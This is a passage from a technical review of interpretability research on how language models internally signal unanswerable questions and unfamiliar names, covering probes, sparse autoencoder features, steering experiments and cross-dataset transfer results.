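log [ p(un) / (1 − p(un)) ]

where p(un) is the probability that the response begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the candidate with the highest value. For Llama, this was always in layer 16 of 32, and for Gemma in layer 26 or 27 of 48.

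The table shows how well the chosen direction classified new questions from the same dataset, measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable questions. "Prompt" refers to the model's own responses to the prompt that invited abstention, and "classifier" refers to a logistic probe.

| Dataset | Llama: prompt | Llama: classifier | Llama: direction | Gemma: prompt | Gemma: classifier | Gemma: direction |
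|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.9 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| RepLiQA | 68.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 62.3 | 98.0 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | 75.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 80.6 |
| MuSiQue | 69.6 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 75.9 |

The classifier did best throughout, and the direction was usually a few points behind. For Gemma, the direction did no better than the prompt on Natural Questions and worse on MuSiQue. The direction's largest advantage over the prompt was on RepLiQA, where Llama declined to answer 42% of the unanswerable questions and the direction flagged 96%.

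### Moving to other datasets

The direction did better than the classifier when Lavi and colleagues tested each detector on datasets they had not used to build it. The classifier's recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the direction.

Recall alone overstates how robust the direction was. With its original threshold, Llama's SQuAD direction flagged 98% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but also 84% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction missed most of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, flagging only 18.5% of them.

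Much of the trouble came from the threshold. In the two-number example, suppose the first number is 5 higher for every question in a second dataset, perhaps because the passages are longer. All the scores rise by 3, so the answerable questions score 5.2 and 6.4 and the unanswerable ones 9.4 and 12.2. The order is unchanged, but the threshold of 4.9 now flags all four questions as unanswerable. Raising it to 7.9 separates the two groups again.

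Lavi and colleagues made the same kind of correction, choosing a new threshold for each dataset from its validation questions. On MuSiQue, the SQuAD direction then classified about 77% of both groups correctly. On average across all pairings, directions from other datasets came within 2.6 points of those built on the dataset itself. However, a developer would need labelled examples of the questions users will ask to choose thresholds this way.

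The comparison with the classifier also became less even, because only the direction got new thresholds. With them, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 21 of 24 pairings of model, training dataset and test dataset, compared with 14 under the original thresholds. Comparing AUROCs would avoid this problem.

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo and He, 2026) provides some independent evidence that differences in means transfer well. Luo and He used a difference in means to decide whether a passage contained an answer. On datasets they had not used to compute it, accuracy fell by less than 3 points on average, from 83%. When they trained the same judgment into changes to the model's activations or weights, accuracy fell by 16 and 22 points. These trained methods differ from a simple logistic probe, so the comparison is only suggestive.

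The unanswerable questions in all the datasets in these tests by Lavi and colleagues are unanswerable for the same reason, and Kamiński and colleagues also found that detectors transfer between datasets that share a reason. Lavi and colleagues also applied their passage-based directions to SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are mostly matters of opinion or ones that nobody can answer, and to CREPE, where they have false premises. With new thresholds, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. Random guessing on a balanced sample would give about 50. Wording may partly explain the SelfAware result, because it separates answerable from unanswerable questions in that dataset quite well by itself.

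False premises seem hard to detect even when the detector is built from questions that contain them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested five models on CREPE with detectors built from other CREPE questions. Difference-in-means detectors had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78, and trained logistic probes had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.59, so the hidden states contained information beyond vocabulary.

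Researchers have found linear signals for other kinds of unanswerable question. Du and Hu report a single direction for formally impossible questions, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes probes that read answerability while a model is still reasoning about a mathematics problem.

### The errors

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that the direction had misclassified, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions. Besides the 26 with wrong labels, they found 12 whose passage contained the answer but did not clearly connect it to the question. Six had grammatical problems, and three needed the article's title. The remaining 53 were real errors.

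One of the wrong labels was for the question "Where is the ileum located in the body?" The dataset listed it as unanswerable, although the passage described the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. One of the grammatical cases asked who was a "MAC agent" when the passage mentioned an MCA agent. The question counts as unanswerable, but a person might reasonably assume a typo and answer it.

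This analysis suggests that the true error rate is lower than reported, but it covers only the apparent errors. Some apparent successes probably have wrong labels too, and correcting those would raise the error rate. The net effect is unclear without a similar check of the apparent successes.

### The question or the coming response?

Lavi and colleagues also added the chosen direction to the models' hidden states at increasing strengths. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction clearly affects whether a model abstains, but steering did not make the models better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, since at full strength they abstained on nearly all of both.

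The result is compatible with two interpretations of the direction. It may represent that the passage does not answer the question, or that the model is about to write "unanswerable".

A simple model shows how the two can become mixed. Suppose that being unanswerable shifts the average hidden state by a vector q, and that being about to abstain shifts it by a vector r. Let a_U be the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and a_A the share of answerable ones. The difference in means is then

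v = q + (a_U − a_A) × r

If q were zero, v would point along r, but a detector built from v would still work to some extent as long as the model abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

Lavi and colleagues used a prompt that invited abstention, which probably made the second term larger. On SQuAD, Llama declined 57% of the unanswerable questions with that prompt and 30% with a plain one. The selection step may have added to the effect, because it favoured the candidate that most raised the probability of "un".

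A detector could identify unanswerable questions quite well just by predicting whether the model is about to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD, MuSiQue and KUQ. Just before each response, they compared the model's highest score for any token that would begin an abstention with its highest score for any other token. In 97.6% of cases, this comparison correctly predicted whether the model would abstain. The difference between the two scores also separated unanswerable from answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, the scores favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, where a separate signal would be most useful.

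Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge the same difficulty in their own work. They built a direction for "unknown" from factual questions, which they sorted by whether a model answered correctly in any of six attempts. The model had declined between 68% and 92% of the questions it never answered correctly, so the direction mainly separates questions that the model will decline from those it will answer correctly.

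Two results suggest that detectors pick up more than whether the model is about to abstain. With the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 seldom abstained on MuSiQue (its F1 was 6.8), so a_U − a_A must have been small, yet the probe's F1 was 78.3. On RepLiQA, Llama answered 58% of the unanswerable questions, while the direction missed only about 4% of all the unanswerable questions. The direction must therefore have flagged at least 93% of the unanswerable questions that Llama answered, even if all the missed questions were among them. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the answerable questions.

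These results do not exclude a weaker version of the same view. A model may be more inclined to abstain on unanswerable questions but still answer them, and a detector could pick up this inclination. The abstentions among lower-ranked responses suggest that this is common. A good test would compare the detector with the token scores that Nguyen and colleagues used, using only questions that the model answers. Neither Slobodkin and colleagues nor Lavi and colleagues report such a test.

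The distinction may not matter much for a gate at first. A leaning towards abstention must come from something in the question or passage, and the gate will work if that leaning tracks answerability well enough. The distinction matters more when a developer changes the prompt or trains the model further, because a detector that depends on how the model tends to respond may stop working when those tendencies change.

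### What shuffled labels can show

A probe may also find meaningless patterns. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and 1,200 training examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels and called the difference between the two probes' accuracies "selectivity".

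In their experiments each word received a random label, so the second probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task rewards pure memorisation and is not much like natural language. For unanswerable questions, a more natural control is to shuffle the labels among the training questions and test the probe on new ones, where its accuracy should be close to chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), on a task about odd and even numbers, probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 50% of the time, while probes trained on the real labels were right over 99.9% of the time.

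A probe that passes this test has learned something that carries over to new questions, but that may not be answerability. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every property of the questions at once, including their wording, their source and the response the model is about to give. The test therefore cannot show which property the probe trained on the real labels used.

Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. The control probe can still use position, so any advantage the real probe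 has over it must come from something else.

The same idea would work for unanswerable questions. A researcher could shuffle the labels separately among questions the model was about to answer and among those it was about to decline. A control probe trained on these labels could still use the coming response, so the real probe would have to outperform it. For surface features, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a more direct check, which is to train a classifier on prompt properties such as length and keywords, and credit the hidden states only with what they add.

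### What interventions can show

Even a probe that detects answerability itself may be reading information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

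Only an intervention can show whether a model uses information in its hidden states. If erasing the information changes the model's behaviour, the model was using it to some degree. Erasure and steering both need to be compared with an arbitrary change of similar size, because some responses are easy to disturb. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", abstention rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions that the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. Random directions with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect came from the "unknown" direction. But where the models had given the same wrong answer consistently, steering raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points.

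Erasure can fail to reveal that a model uses some information, because the model may also hold it elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the information is necessary. Slobodkin and colleagues erased more, removing everything that a linear classifier could read from the state. But they did this only at the final layer, from which the model directly computes its next token. We would expect an effect there if the erased information concerned the coming response.

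Interventions therefore do little to distinguish the two accounts of what Lavi and colleagues' direction represents, because a vector meaning "the passage has no answer" and one meaning "write *unanswerable*" should both make the model abstain. A more revealing test would change the required response. The researchers could find a direction with a prompt that asks for "unanswerable", then test it with one that asks for "N/A" or for an explanation of what is missing. If adding the direction produced the new response, it could not merely represent the old word. To rule out a general tendency to decline, they would also need a task in which the model reports that information is missing and then gives its best guess.

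## Which internal features track what a model knows?

A question about the birthplace of a little-known basketball player differs from the passage-based questions used to build most of these detectors because nothing in it is missing or wrong. Detecting that a model cannot answer it therefore requires a signal that depends on what the model has learned as well as on the prompt.

Much of the evidence for such signals comes from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels. Researchers then use labels to find features that respond to the property they care about.

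### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

Given a hidden state h, the autoencoder first computes a list of activations, a, with one number for each feature:

a = JumpReLU(h·W_enc + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights and b_enc a list of constants. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The autoencoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum:

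ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b_dec

The vector d₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is its activation, and so on for the rest, while b_dec is another list of constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of nonzero activations)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt state is from the original. The second adds a fixed penalty, λ, for every active feature. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Both are exact, but the second option has a smaller penalty because it uses one feature instead of two.

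To steer with feature j, a researcher replaces h with h + αd_j. In the rebuilt state, this amounts to raising the feature's activation by α.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that respond to what a model knows about a person or thing. They worked mainly with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts that the database lists about each.

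The researchers labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. They acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess a fact about a name it has never seen, or know facts it wasn't asked for.

They then read the features at the last token of each name. If a feature is active on a share f_unknown of the unknown names and a share f_known of the known ones, its separation score for unknown names is

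s = f_unknown − f_known

The score for known names is the same difference with the opposite sign. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities, and another scores 0.6 on all four. They would choose the second, because its lowest score is 0.6 and the first's is 0.1. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

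The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the top feature for known names was active on the real versions. The unknown-name feature could have been responding to the odd text in these examples, but it was also active on a player called Wilson Brown, whose name consists of two ordinary words. Features for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended.

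Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using features from autoencoders trained on the base version. Without steering, the model sometimes declined to answer 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of name, and adding the known-name feature lowered them slightly.

They also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown-name direction. If d is that direction, with length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the hidden state becomes

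W_new = W − W·dᵀ·d

Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering result that the model ordinarily uses the direction when it declines. The steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and adding a vector that large may have effects that never occur in normal use, although the researchers did compare it with steering along ten random features.

The figure of nearly 100% also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from questions that the model should have declined anyway. For names the model knows, Ferrando and colleagues show an example in which steering made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

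The features also affected how the model retrieves facts through its attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from one token to another. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early heads gather the pieces of the name into its last token. Later heads attend to that token and carry the requested fact to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These later heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-name feature increased it.

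The unknown-name feature seems to both signal that a fact is missing and weaken the step that would retrieve it. This is harmless if the model never learned the fact, but if the feature activates by mistake, it could stop the model from recalling something it has learned.

When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it favored "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted this preference in the expected direction, but only slightly.

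### The default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that it imitates part of the model's computation instead of only rebuilding its hidden states. They used it to graph, for a single prompt, how features excite or inhibit one another as the model computes the first word of its response. They then tested the graph by changing features in the model.

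One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The graph suggests the following steps:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant excite a group of "can't answer" features. The model therefore starts out inclined to decline.
2. The tokens of the name, together with a feature for first names in general, excite "unfamiliar name" features. These add to the activity of the "can't answer" group.
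3. Other features respond to the mention of sport and push the model to name one. The push to decline is stronger, so the reply begins with an apology.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan excite "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The model's inclination to decline seems to come from its training as an assistant. When the prompt wasn't formatted as a conversation, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

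Several interventions support this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, once chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, which does not fit the simple version of the account.

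The mechanism may also explain some confident errors. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. In the Karpathy prompt, some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Haiku probably recognised Karpathy's name, which inhibited the "can't answer" features even though it could not recall a paper by him.

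For these case studies, the researchers chose a few prompts where the method gave a clear picture, and they report many others where it did not. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests that the graph leaves out part of the mechanism. The graph also doesn't show whether the model has any deeper grasp of its own knowledge. The model may only have learned that it can usually answer questions about familiar names.

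### Replications and failures in 2026

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) is the closest replication. It used Polish questions of the form "Who is this person?" and steered Gemma-4-12B with the difference between its mean activations for well-known and unfamiliar athletes. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of those about obscure or invented ones. Steering it strongly towards "unfamiliar" made it decline every question about well-known athletes. When steered towards "familiar", it no longer declined any questions about obscure or invented athletes and made up biographies instead.

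Each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to build it. Random directions of the same size made the model's text incoherent, so comparing against them does not show that familiarity is the only direction with this effect.

In a wider comparison of four models from different families, probes distinguished real from invented names in every model, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that saw only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so spelling explains some of the probes' performance. But only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about real cities.

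Familiarity also did not ensure a correct answer. Even for the most popular tenth of real names, Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time. This resembles the Karpathy error in Haiku, but on a much larger scale.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Ferrando and colleagues had steered successfully. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, and one sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. But amplifying this feature by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer.

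The two results may not conflict. Galeone and colleagues used a feature in layer 22 of 26, while the best features for unknown names in the earlier work were in the middle layers. A signal that appears so late has few layers left in which to affect the output. The invented names that Galeone and colleagues used may also have been too easy to spot. The length of the vector that represents the name before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of them correctly.

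A difference-in-means direction separated the two groups perfectly but was no better for steering, and it made the model decline less often. Steering worked with a direction built from the model's output vocabulary, mostly from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", with a smaller contribution from words such as "cannot". On a new set of questions, this direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions such as a nonexistent treaty. It caused one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real things.

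The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports a third, smaller and less formal test, which attempted to repeat the Jordan and Batkin experiments on the base version of the model. In the Batkin prompt, the author boosted 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. This raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. Stronger boosting made the output meaningless.

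This is limited evidence about familiarity, because features specific to Michael Jordan presumably include some for basketball, while a feature for familiar names in general would not favour any one sport. The removal experiments showed no effect specific to these features. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did removing the same number of random features. The base model also did not decline to answer by default, which is expected if that default comes from later training.

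Haiku declines by default, but chat training does not always produce this default. In the ten open chat models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the parts that promote an answer acted in earlier layers than the parts that promote abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. These models seem to favor answering at first and then adjust in later layers. However, most of the questions in that work were about passages, so the difference from Haiku may lie partly in the task.

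Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, also seems to answer by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested it on 784 factual questions, and it declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. On obscure facts from before that date, it was wrong two-thirds of the time and never declined. Nearly all the questions about recent events named a year, so the model may have learned to decline questions with recent dates but not questions about obscure facts. A search of its sparse autoencoder features found some that promote refusals, but no single feature for wrong answers. That would make sense if wrong answers come from the ordinary process of answering, with the fact missing.

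### Predicting whether the answer will be correct

Whether a model recognizes a name is only a rough guide to what it can answer, as the Karpathy example shows. A more direct approach is to train a detector on the model's successes and failures.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states can predict correct answers in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They then sorted the hidden states by whether the model went on to answer correctly, and used the difference between the two groups' means as the detector.

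The researchers compared the hidden-state direction with two alternatives. One was asking the model how confident it was. The other was a classifier trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA itself, this classifier did slightly better than the direction. On other datasets, the direction usually did better than both alternatives. The table shows its margin over the better one.

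| Test questions | Gain in AUROC over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| GSM8K word problems | No method predicted well |

The direction performed robustly with 160 examples, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full set of more than 48,000. Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" unprompted, and this behavior was strongly related to the detector's score.

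The text classifier probably learned which TriviaQA topics were hard for a model, and that would help little with questions about birth years or Olympic medals. The hidden states evidently contained information that transferred better to other kinds of questions, but it may not be a judgment about the answer the model is about to give. Models tend to know more about famous people and large cities, so a detector that measured only fame could do reasonably well on the factual datasets.

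*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a stricter check against surface features, using the best of four question-based classifiers as the baseline. One of the four could use a label for the question's expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved predictions of correctness over this baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, within the variation between test runs. On the obscure questions, it made predictions slightly worse.

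The results for Llama 3.2 3B were much better. On two sets of trivia questions, the hidden state added 21 to 25 points, and a probe trained on one dataset kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when applied to others. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such step. This may be why Llama's signal is clearer, but nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without that step.

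Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature with a similar function in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. Among questions the model attempted, the feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on statements about unknown or undisclosed things, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### An error to come and a question without an answer

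Detectors for familiar names, errors the model is about to make, and unanswerable questions should often give different results. The table shows what an ideal version of each would output for five questions, assuming the model tries to answer.

| Question | Unfamiliar name? | Coming error? | Unanswerable as put? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was LeBron James born? | No | No | No |
| Where was a little-known player born? | Yes | Probably | No |
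| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy (asked of Haiku) | No | Yes | No |
| When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is the capital of Norlandia? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector of unfamiliar names would miss the Orwell question, because both the author and the book are famous. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their error predictor only on answerable questions, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a false premise, although an ideal error predictor would flag this question because any date would be wrong. This fits the finding in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that the two tasks need different signals.

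Retraining a model can change which questions it gets wrong, so a developer would then have to collect new labels for an error detector, while the label for the Orwell question would still be correct. A warning of a likely error also doesn't indicate whether the system should search for a missing fact or correct a premise.

### Do features detect better than probes?

An interpretable feature might work across many kinds of question, whereas a probe may rely on quirks of its training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a chat version of Gemma 2, using sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer.

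Researchers used 2,000 SQuAD questions to look for single features whose activation at the last token predicted whether the passage contained the answer. They also trained ordinary linear probes on the same questions. In layer 31, the best features classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly, and the probes about 90%. The probes have an advantage because they learn a weight for every number in the hidden state, while a feature detector learns only a scale and a constant.

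They then applied these detectors to other datasets:

- **Equations.** The prompt gives values for some variables and asks for a result that may depend on a variable without a value. Several features and the probe did well.
- **IDK.** These questions are in the style of SQuAD. A few features matched the probe.
- **Celebrities.** The prompt names a person and asks whether the model knows their age. Some features did fairly well and the probe did badly.
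- **BoolQ.** These are yes-or-no questions about a passage. Performance was poor, although the task is close to SQuAD.

The celebrity questions concern what the model knows, so there was no obvious reason to expect a probe trained on SQuAD to work on them. The failure on BoolQ is more surprising. The dataset's builders created its unanswerable items by pairing questions with passages from similar items, which may produce a different kind of mismatch from SQuAD's. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead, results on the other datasets were generally worse.

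Layer 20 had features that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search based on SQuAD had not picked them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. So the autoencoder may contain the right features even if researchers have no reliable way to find them. A developer with labelled examples from the new dataset could find those features, but could use the same examples to train a probe instead. The researchers found no features for answerability in the autoencoders they tried for Llama 3.

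Features may be more useful for changing what a model does. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used them to make models abstain more selectively. Their main model was LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images. They built 20,000 unanswerable questions by pairing questions with the wrong images, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct answer from the options.

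From these they kept only the unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined, and compared them with answerable questions that it got right. In the earlier formula v = q + (a_U − a_A) × r, this choice sets a_U to 1 and a_A to 0, so v includes all of r, the contribution of the coming response. This helps with steering but makes it harder to tell whether the features represent the problem with the question or the decision to decline.

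Steering added the directions of the top three features for abstaining and subtracted those of the top three for answering. A gate adjusted the strength for each question:

g = 1 / (1 + e^−((u − τ)/T))

Here u is the average activation of the abstention features at the end of the prompt. The researchers set τ halfway between the average values of u for the abstention and answering groups, and T to a quarter of the distance between them. A typical question from the abstention group therefore has (u − τ)/T = 2 and receives 88% of the full push, while a typical question from the answering group receives 12%.

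The table compares the method with the unsteered model, the best of six methods that reject answers the model seems unsure of, and "dense" steering, which applies the same approach to raw hidden states without an autoencoder. The first row gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The other rows give the share of question pairs in which the model answered the answerable version correctly and declined the unanswerable one.

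| Why the question is unanswerable | Unsteered | Best uncertainty method | Dense steering | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image does not support an answer (UNK-VQA) | 35.2 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Correct option missing | 24.6 | 41.3 | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| Options do not fit the question | 37.2 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| Question does not fit the image | 53.4 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 57.6 |

Features did better than dense steering on every test, but by only half a point on the first. The uncertainty methods did clearly best when the problem was in the list of options. If the image shows a red car but "red" is not among the options, the question still has an answer, and the features may not detect that the model cannot select it.

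The best feature separated the two groups in the constructed data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. On the separate test sets, it detected some kinds of unanswerable questions better than others. It worked best when the image, question and options did not fit together, which was also the problem in many of the constructed examples.

The same dependence appeared in text. Hasanov and colleagues used the altered mathematics problems in SUM to find features in Qwen3.5-2B. Steering with these features raised the harmonic mean on other mathematics problems from 71.1 to 77.6, compared with 76.1 for the best uncertainty method, but lowered it on MuSiQue from 61.1 to 59.9. The researchers suggest that a missing fact in MuSiQue becomes apparent only after the model has combined several passages, which may be too late for features read at the end of the prompt. However, in models several times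 larger, the probes that Lavi and colleagues trained on their variant of MuSiQue detected missing facts before the response began. The information may therefore be present at that point in larger models, along a direction that a search through mathematics problems would not find.

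## Is there one signal for every kind of unanswerable question?

The features that Hasanov and colleagues found with altered mathematics problems did not help when a passage lacked the answer, but in tests by Heindrich and colleagues, several features chosen using passages also worked on equations. These results leave two hypotheses open. A model may have one general signal that a question has no justified answer, whether because of a missing quantity, an unhelpful passage or an unsolved problem. Or it may have a separate signal for each reason a question is unanswerable, even though the right response is always some form of abstention.

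If one signal covers every kind of unanswerable question, a developer can train a detector on whatever labelled questions are easiest to collect. If each kind has its own signal, the training data needs examples of every kind that users might ask, because the detector will miss any that are left out.

### What the hypotheses predict

A researcher can test whether the signal is general by computing one direction from questions with missing quantities and another from questions that nobody can answer. If the signal is general, the two directions should point almost the same way, and a detector built from one kind of question should work almost as well on the other. If each kind has its own signal, the directions should be roughly perpendicular, as unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always are, and a detector built from one kind should do no better than guessing on the other.

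The directions may also overlap in part. Let θ be the angle between them. If the hidden states in each group follow a bell curve and spread out equally in all directions, then

AUROC after transfer = Φ(z × cos θ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the value at which Φ(z) equals the AUROC of a detector built for the test questions themselves. If that AUROC is 0.98, z is about 2.05 and the formula gives these results:

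| Angle between directions | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.96 |
| 60° | 0.85 |
| 80° | 0.64 |
| 90° | 0.50 |
| 110° | 0.24 |

Two directions 60° apart would produce an AUROC of 0.85 after transfer, so that score is not strong evidence for a general signal. The table is only a rough guide because real hidden states do not spread out equally in all directions.

Transfer can also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to why a question is unanswerable. It may succeed because two detectors both respond to signs that the model is about to abstain, or to a style of wording that their training datasets share. It can fail when the question format changes, even if the reason the question is unanswerable stays the same. For example, the single-turn probes that Kamiński and colleagues trained mostly failed to detect missing information in conversations.

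### Transfer within and across grounds

Kamiński and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two hypotheses, using six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They chose two datasets for each of three reasons a question can be unanswerable: SUM and UMWP for mathematics problems with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue for passages that don't contain the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ for questions that nobody can answer. From KUQ they kept only questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals. They took 600 questions from each dataset (568 from SUM), half of them unanswerable.

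They trained a logistic probe for each model and dataset, then applied it to other datasets without changing its weights or input scaling. For each model, all the probes used the layer where probes did best on average on their own datasets. The average AUROC on those datasets at that layer was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model.

| Datasets | Same ground? | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|
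| SUM and UMWP, both directions | Yes | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| SQuAD and MuSiQue, both directions | Yes | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD, both directions | No | 0.66 to 0.94, or 0.38 to 0.94 after a change of layer |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, both directions | No | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | No | 0.46 to 0.57 |

For every model, probes transferred between datasets with the same ground. Vocabulary can't explain this, because a classifier given only the words did poorly on all four datasets. But the two mathematics datasets also share a format and several types of edit, and the two passage datasets both consist of factual questions about supplied text. The probes may therefore depend on the format as well as the ground.

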